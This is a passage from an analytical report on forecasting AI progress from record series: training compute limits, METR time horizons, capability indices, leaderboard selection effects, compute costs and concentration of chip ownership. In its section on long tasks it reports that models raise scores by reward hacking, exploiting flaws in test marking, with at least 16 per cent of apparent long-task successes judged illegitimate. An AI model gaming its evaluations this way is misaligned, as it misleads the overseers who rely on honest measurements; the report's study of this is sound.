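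Length is the part with the clearest limit. A developer who starts a run today commits to today's methods and, to a large extent, today's chips, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and that better chips and algorithms together make computing g times more productive each year. A run of L years must start L years before that date, so its useful output is proportional to

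L × g^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1 / ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and the price-performance of chips 1.35-fold. Then g is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. Algorithmic progress could be as slow as 2-fold or as fast as 6-fold, which would make the best length about 12 months or less than 6.

The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, runs will reach the limit on length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster, but the number of chips in the world would then limit growth.

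### The largest run and all the world's chips

No run can use more chips than exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation. The stock tripled during 2025. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The largest run is growing faster than the stock would at either rate.

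A date for the collision needs some assumptions:

- The record follows the 5-fold line from Grok 4, which puts it at 1.1 × 10^27 operations at the end of 2025.
- At that time the world had 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 35 per cent.
- A run lasts nine months at most.

In nine months, all those chips could perform 1.3 × 10^29 operations, about 120 times the record. If the stock grows g-fold a year and one run can use a share s of it, the number of years until the two lines meet is

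ln(120 × s) / ln(5 / g)

| Share of the world's chips in one run | Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | Stock grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | late 2032 | 2035 |
| 10% | 2029 | late 2030 |
| 5% | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |

Nobody will put every AI chip in the world into one run, so the top row is only an upper limit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the operating total for all its work, including answering users. You told Transformer that tying up half of the company's chips for three months would be "pretty irresponsible". The bottom row is therefore the most realistic, unless the leading companies increase their share.

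OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year through 2025. If that growth continued while the world's total tripled each year, and OpenAI put at most the same fraction of its chips into any one run, the date in the table's bottom row would move to about 2034. By then the largest run would use half of the world's chips, which seems very unlikely.

The same check would have ruled out the 2018 trend. By July 2025, a training run on that trend would have needed to use every AI chip operating at the end of the year for more than two and a half years. The estimates behind this calculation could be wrong by a factor of two, but an error that large would move the dates by only 12 to 16 months.

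### Buildings, money and power

A run on one site faces a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A developer would need that entire site for about 110 days to reach the 5 × 10^27 FLOP that the 5-fold line gives for December 2026.

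Construction plans allow the same check for future runs. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A nine-month run on the whole site would use about 3 × 10^28 operations, a third of what the 5-fold line gives for autumn 2028. Developers can connect several sites, but this is less efficient.

Costs have grown more slowly than compute because chips now deliver more computation per dollar. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's figure in November 2026 was 3.5-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4, which cost about $500 million, a run would cost $10 billion in late 2027 at the faster rate or late 2028 at the slower one, and $100 billion in 2029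 or 2031.

A $100 billion run would be only a tenth of the roughly $1 trillion a year that companies were spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026. But this spending cannot keep rising as it has. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, 4-fold annual growth would require the spending to more than double each year, which is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the whole economy.

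A calculation based on power gives a similar date. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres drew up to 1.9 gigawatts to run the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The company's computing power per watt had been improving by about a third each year. If that improvement continues, a nine-month run on the 5-fold line at the start of 2030 would need about 30 gigawatts, the same amount that Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so the sites for such a run would have to be under construction by 2028.

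Epoch AI expects the trends to continue through 2030, but the calculations here suggest that 5-fold annual growth would be hard to sustain much beyond 2028. Growth of 3-fold a year would stay within the expected supply of chips for much longer and still produce a new record most years.

### What the largest run can forecast

The series is most useful for forecasting things that depend directly on the size of a run. A developer planning a run five times larger needs about five times as much chip time, and has to order the chips and arrange the power well in advance. The trend gives suppliers and grid operators a rough idea of how large the biggest sites must become. It is a worse guide to total chip demand. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, so a forecast of all chip orders should start from chip sales.

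The trend also shows how quickly a fixed legal threshold goes out of date. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 used twice the threshold amount in 2023, and Grok 4 used 50 times the threshold amount in 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates to a median of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval from 103 to 306. For a model near the threshold, a regulator needs the developer's figures, because the error in an outside estimate can easily be larger than the model's distance from the threshold.

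The largest run has become a poor guide to capability. Grok 4 used more pre-training than any earlier model, but Transformer reported that assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Lohn said of its developers, "They kind of tried to brute force their way to a result." Epoch AI's capabilities index rose faster after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, while the training compute of the leading models was growing more slowly than that of the largest run.

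Post-training may soon bring the two closer together again. Epoch AI cites one estimate that compute for reasoning methods is growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would add substantially to the total for the whole run. The size of that addition depends on what people count. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, in a separate column. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total.

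Compute used after training matters too. A reasoning model can run longer on a problem and produce a better answer with the same training compute. Two companies could train identical models and get very different results, depending on how many chips each had left to run them.

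## The most capable AI model

Because training compute has become a poor guide to capability, forecasters test the models directly. They usually plot each model's result against its release date and fit a line through the results that were the best to date. This trend in records rises when models improve, but it can also rise because developers submit more models or train them for the tests.

### Tasks timed on people

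The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and takes no payment from their developers for the testing. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability. A task's length is the time skilled people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
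2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and tokens.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half.
4. METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

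The curve in the third step is a logistic one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task length, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b determines how fast success falls. The 80 per cent horizon is then h × 4^(−1/b). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, are about 12 hours at 50 per cent and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 per cent. That makes b about 0.6, a very flat curve, on which a tenfold longer task lowers the chance of success only from 80 to 50 per cent.

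A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

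### Several doubling times from one series

In March 2025 METR reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models (METR 2026). The last column converts the new doubling times into yearly growth.

| Models in the line | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
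|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Over two years, the horizon would grow 13-fold at the first rate and about 300-fold at the last. The choice of start date therefore matters far more than the statistical error within any one row. For the new line since 2023, the range of error for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for that period had hardly changed by October 2026, at about 129 days.

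The choice of tasks matters too. With the new tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. This made the line steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve instead. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The longest horizon crossed the flat stretch as it rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore come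 from how little the tasks increase in difficulty over that stretch. But the horizon then rose from one hour to twelve in less than a year, doubling every 97 days, over a range where Fithian's curve is nearly linear.

### The top of the task range

On 8 May 2026, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview and added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take them eight hours or more, so the estimates for the best models are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 170 to 729, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12 when METR corrected a statistical mistake.

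Cheating is also harder to notice on long tasks. Models can raise their scores by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the marking. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, because the times for those tasks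 would then be too short.

METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon, and it cautions against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new set of evaluations, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

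### An index made from many tests

Epoch AI takes a different approach. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, as standardised tests of AI models are called. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, chosen so that the scores fit

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

as closely as possible. Easy benchmarks separate weak models and hard ones separate strong models. Models that have taken both kinds connect the two ends of the scale, so the index can keep rising after one test has become too easy.

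The unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI originally set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Which model is the most capable depends on how much weight each subject gets.

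An arbitrary unit also makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up, because stretching the top of the scale would turn a straight line into an accelerating one. Comparing several measures therefore helps. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four it examined, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon. Two straight lines fitted best, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fitted each measure nearly as well but would give quite different forecasts.

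### Twice as fast, or 1.4 times

The choice of series became important in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public evidence for the estimate is largely AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

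| Series | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The second row comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Both Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, give the figure of 1.4. This figure lies outside the first row's interval because that interval covers error within one series, not the choice of series.

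METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was. The speed-up is a ratio, so a low starting rate inflates it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and put Anthropic's recent trend at 29 points a year. A speed-up of 1.9 then implies an earlier rate of 15 points a year, while 1.4 would imply 21. The second explanation is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If that tuning especially inflated their earlier gains, the combined series would understate the speed-up and Anthropic's own series would be the better measure.

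On the first of the two readings, the true figure is closer to 1.4 and part of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic catching up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR named slow earlier growth and overfitting to benchmarks as reasons its estimate might be too high. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

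The shape of the line is also uncertain. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, though the public models alone could support that reading. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that the data match a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The difference matters for a forecast because a steeper slope continues, while a jump may not happen again.

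Conclusions drawn from the estimated speed-up magnify its uncertainty. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers must be working. If half of the earlier progress came from training compute and half from better algorithms, and only the algorithmic half sped up, a total speed-up of 1.9 requires algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast. New algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of 2.8, or about 8-fold. Starting from a speed-up of 1.4 gives about 3-fold. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives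 at roughly 10-fold, but calls this very uncertain.

### How much of a lead is luck

When several models are close together, the best score is partly luck. If 20 equally good models take a test with a standard error of 2 points, the top score will overstate its model's ability by about 3.7 points on average and exceed the second-highest score by 0.9 points. This error matters a lot for deciding which model is ahead but much less for estimating the long-run trend. With 100 equally good models, the top score would be 5.0 points too high on average. On a series that rises by 15 points a year, the extra 1.3 points equal about one month of progress.

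METR's estimates of time horizons have larger errors. If five models had the same true horizon and independent errors as large as those for Claude Opus 4.5, the longest of the five estimates would be about 50 per cent too long. The actual bias is probably smaller because the models all attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error.

Developers can also select for lucky scores. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, rates models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many variants before publishing one. Meta tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. To show how much chance matters, Singh's team submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

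LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test variants, that the policy was public and that it published a score only for the model a developer released. It also objected to the paper's simulations, which treated differences between variants as chance, and compared this to calling a basketball league's best shooter merely lucky.

The objection is partly right, because variants differ and choosing the best is an ordinary way to improve a product. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error is also 10. The winner will then score about 28 points above the average variant, with 14 points from real superiority and 14 from error. New votes after release will gradually remove the error if the company releases the same model. Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one that reached second place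 in April 2025. The second-place version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

### Finished tests and hidden models

A benchmark scored as a percentage has a ceiling of 100 per cent, regardless of how capable AI becomes. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The record can now rise by only 2.4 percentage points, even if the next model is much better.

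A benchmark score that follows an S-curve rises quickly as models improve only while the best models are in the middle of its range. The best score on Tier 4 went from one end of the range to the other in fourteen months. A straight-line extrapolation of the percentage would have predicted too little progress at first and a score above 100% soon afterwards. An index such as the ECI avoids this problem only if its maintainers keep adding harder tests, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated too.

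The public record also trails the best model in existence because companies use models internally before they release them. At 29 points a year, a three-month delay puts the public record about 7 points behind, which is more than the 4 points separating the first and third models on Lee's list. METR's horizons add to the delay because METR publishes them only for public models, after at least one or two weeks of testing. If companies start holding models back longer, the chart will show a slowdown that has not happened in their laboratories.

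### Ordinary work inside the laboratories

The tasks in METR's main series are clearly defined by design. Employees give their AI systems much vaguer ones, and two leading developers have measured how well the systems handle them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its own researchers' use of coding agents, models that write and run code by themselves. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without human help rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

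Drawing METR's logistic curve through the middle of those two bands gives rough horizons for ordinary work.

| OpenAI's internal work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace since 2023, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. The 80 per cent figures are less reliable because they extend the curve well below two hours, but they agree with a more careful comparison. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times the horizon seen at OpenAI and 41 times the one seen at Google. These ratios imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

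Naam's benchmark horizons are themselves extrapolations, since he converts ECI scores into METR horizons, and some exceed the 16 hours that METR considers reliable. Impossible requests may also explain part of the gap, an objection that Naam discusses. If no agent could meet 15 per cent of the requests, agents would need to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. This would drastically shorten the 80 per cent horizon but affect the 50 per cent horizon much less. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is a strong reason not to read benchmark horizons as forecasts of office work.

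The average also covers very different jobs. OpenAI estimated success at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own tasks. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

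### When the frontier becomes cheap

Most people do not use the best model, so how long its abilities take to spread matters as much as the record itself. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by about three months on average. The delay is longer for models that people can run on their own machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming graphics card could match frontier models from six to twelve months earlier.

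Prices fall quickly as well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that is 50 times too expensive for everyday use becomes affordable in about 18 months:

ln 50 / ln 13 = 1.5 years

Costs can fall much faster in single examples. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a fall of at least 80-fold a year. But this too is a record series, since it follows the cheapest model to reach that score, and a small model can match an old score through training aimed at similar questions. The 13-fold average is a safer basis for a forecast.

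Even when a better model is available, people may not choose it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that before GPT-5 only 7 per cent of ChatGPT's subscribers and fewer than 1 per cent of its free users had been using reasoning models each day. Within days of GPT-5's release, those shares rose to 24 per cent of subscribers and 7 per cent of free users, mainly because GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically. Automatic switching therefore did more to spread the use of reasoning than months of progress in the most capable models. In mid-2025 only about 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, so the typical firm was not using any model for that purpose.

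### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's original trend predicted well at first. If the horizon kept doubling every 196 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of August 2025 would have a horizon of 1 hour 40 minutes. GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks was 2 hours 18 minutes, with an interval that easily included the forecast. METR judged progress during 2025 consistent with the historical trend, but after that the forecasts were too low.

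| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 196-day doubling, August 2025 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| 196-day doubling, February 2026 | 3.4 hours | about 12 hours |
| 196-day doubling from Claude Opus 4.5, date of a 16-hour horizon | October 2026 | apparently by May 2026 |
| Professional forecasters in 2021, best score on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, speed-up of AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 | about 2 at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |

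All the errors are underestimates. METR had noted in March 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had data from only a handful of models. A four-month doubling would have given about 7 hours for February 2026, much closer to the result. The long trend was the more cautious choice, but it was wrong because it gave the slow early years as much weight as the recent ones.

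Mowshowitz and Naam disagree about whether AI is keeping pace with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate for Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google saw in their own work at 80 per cent success. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz compares the scenario with the rate of improvement on benchmarks, while Naam compares it with reliability in everyday use.

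### Which questions need the best model

A forecast of when a dangerous ability will first appear should track the most capable model, because one model is enough. That model may be unreleased, so a forecaster should add the expected lead of internal models to the public trend. An attacker often does not need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 88 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon may therefore be too strict a measure for such risks, and the flat logistic curve implies that models succeed 10 per cent of the time on much longer tasks.

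For widespread misuse, the relevant date is when a cheap or downloadable model gains the ability. Forecasters can estimate it by using the frontier trend to date when the leading models will gain the ability, then adding the lag, which Epoch AI's 2025 estimates place between three months and a year. Safeguards on the leading models affect the first date but do little to change the second once others have trained open models with the same ability.

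Forecasts about jobs and productivity almost always need typical values. An employer cares about how often the work is right without checking, what it costs and whether staff use the tool, and records don't measure any of these. The 80 per cent horizon in OpenAI's offices barely rose over seven months in which frontier models repeatedly broke records. Employers with less technical staff and messier data may well see lower figures than OpenAI does.

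AI's effect on AI research falls between these cases. The researchers work at the few companies that have the best models, including unreleased ones, and can afford to run them at great length. They ordinarily use frontier models, so the benchmark trend for those models is more relevant to their work than to work at other employers. But how reliably the models handle the researchers' own vague and unfinished tasks still limits how much faster they can work.

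## Concentration in AI: the leader, the rivals and the total

Concentration in AI depends on the leader's size relative to the total. A record series contains only the leader, so we can't tell from it whether the leading companies are pulling away from everyone else, even though each new record makes it look that way.

Suppose the largest AI company has 30 of the world's 100 units of computing power. Over the next few years its holding grows fourfold, to 120, while the world total grows fivefold, to 500. The record has quadrupled, but the company's share has fallen from 30 to 24 per cent. In general,

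new share = old share × (leader's growth / total's growth)

so the share rises only if the leader grows faster than the total.

### Measures of concentration

The leader's share doesn't depend on how the rivals divide the rest. The combined share of the top few members, often four or five, includes the closest rivals. The gap between first and tenth, as a ratio or a difference, shows how far the leader is ahead of rivals further down the ranking. The Herfindahl index uses every member, since it is the sum of all the squared shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n equal members, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal members that would produce the same value.

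These measures can move in opposite directions. In the example, suppose ten rivals start with 7 units each, and three end with 101 each and the other seven with 11 each.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member (the record) | 30 | 120 |
| Leader's share | 30% | 24% |
| Share of the top four | 51% | 85% |
| First divided by tenth | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.139 | 0.183 |

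The leader's share fell because three rivals nearly caught up, but those four companies are now far ahead of the other seven. By the Herfindahl index, the field used to be about as concentrated as one with seven equal companies, and is now about as concentrated as one with five or six.

### When newcomers dilute the leader

Adding members to a field tends to raise its record. In a field with a Pareto tail, the tail index α determines what happens to the leader's share. If α is above 1, the average size is finite and the total grows in proportion to the number of members, n. The largest member grows only in proportion to n^(1/α), so its share is proportional to

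n^(1/α − 1)

and shrinks towards zero as n grows. If α is below 1, the average is infinite and a few giants make up most of the total, which then also grows as n^(1/α). The leader's share no longer shrinks. In a large field, all the other members together have on average α/(1 − α) times as much as the leader, whatever their number.

The table takes a minimum size of 1 and gives the largest member its median size.

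| Tail index α | Members | Largest member | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 28 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 593 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 21,000 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 208 million | 59% |

The record rises steeply in both fields, but only the first becomes less concentrated as it grows. When α is just above 1, concentration falls very slowly. With the α of 1.12 estimated earlier for billionaires, doubling their number would cut the largest fortune's share by only about 7 per cent of its value.

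### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them, both in H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. The figures for the next four owners are also Epoch AI's, taken from an article reposted on longform.social. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five developers with the most computing power. The table shows each owner's share of the 20 million sold and each user's share of the 16 million probably in operation.

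| Owner | Share | User | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | OpenAI | 11% |
| Microsoft | 17% | Google DeepMind | 10% |
| Amazon | 13% | Anthropic | 7% |
| Meta | 11% | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6% |
| Oracle | 5% | SpaceXAI | 4% |
| These five | 71% | These five | 38% |

The two halves describe much the same chips, but ownership is far more concentrated than use. The five owners contribute 0.124 to the Herfindahl index, and the five users only 0.033. Epoch AI says that a significant minority of chips belong to owners it lists only as "Other". If none of those owners is larger than Oracle, the full index for owners is at most 0.14, about the same as if seven or eight owners had equal shares.

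OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use from the owners in the first column. Google and Meta use much of their own capacity to serve cloud customers and to choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The five users' share would be 51 per cent with Epoch AI's lower figure of 12 million in operation.

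It isn't clear who the largest user is, because the 90 per cent intervals overlap. OpenAI's runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind's from 1.01 to 2.55 million. The distribution of use can also change without anyone building new capacity. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Applied to the 2025 figures, that contract would raise the Herfindahl index among the five laboratories from 0.222 to 0.236, while the leader's share and the ownership of every chip would stay the same.

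Both kinds of concentration have been rising. Epoch AI finds that the five largest owners' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share of use went from roughly 7 to 11 per cent during 2025, because its computing power grew faster than the world's. Epoch AI gives a simple projection for OpenAI and Anthropic together. If they start with 20 per cent and grow 33 per cent faster than the total each year, their share after t years is

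20% × 1.33^t

which is 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. The projection can't continue much beyond that, since the two companies would then be most of the total. It also depends on a difference between two growth rates that Epoch AI has observed for only a year or two.

### The fastest supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) takes both the record and the sector totals from one dataset of about 500 systems that can train large models. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Companies' share of the combined performance rose from 40 to 80 per cent, as the performance of their leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities.

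That is a large shift towards private ownership, but it doesn't show how concentrated ownership is among companies. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and does so unevenly, including about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues therefore decided against calculating each company's share.

Incomplete data exaggerate the leader's share in particular, since everybody knows about the largest system and many smaller ones go unreported. In March 2025 the record holder, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. This was about 18 per cent of the total in the dataset, but only 2 to 4 per cent of the estimated true total. China's share is uncertain for similar reasons. It hosted 15 per cent of the performance in the dataset, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.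 (The second figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.)

TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers that have submitted a result, allows a cleaner comparison because it gives the performance of the first and last machines and the total for the list. The American system El Capitan still ranked first in November 2025, and *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) quotes the last-place and total figures for that list. A new Chinese machine, LineShine, took the record in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The November 2026 figures come from 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. Performance is in exaflop/s, or 10^18 operations a second.

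| | November 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 1.809 | 2.198 | 2.198 |
| Sum of all 500 | 14.99 | 18.74 | 19.57 |
| Leader's share | 12.1% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| Share of the top ten | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| First divided by tenth | 7.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| First divided by last | 704 | 826 | 769 |

LineShine raised the record by 22 per cent in half a year, but the leader's share fell because the list's total grew by 25 per cent. The gap between first and tenth narrowed, while the gap between first and last widened. The same list could therefore be used to argue that supercomputing had become more concentrated or less, depending on the measure.

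The list is a poor guide to AI, though. Submission is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues note that cloud companies have little reason to interrupt profitable work to run the test. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more precise than AI training needs. On a mixed-precision test closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth, with less than half El Capitan's score. Only 27 new systems joined the list in November 2026, the fewest since it began in 1993, and its organisers attribute this to new hardware going into AI data centres. The sum of all 500 systems therefore leaves out most of the growth in the world's computing power.

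### How close the rivals' scores are

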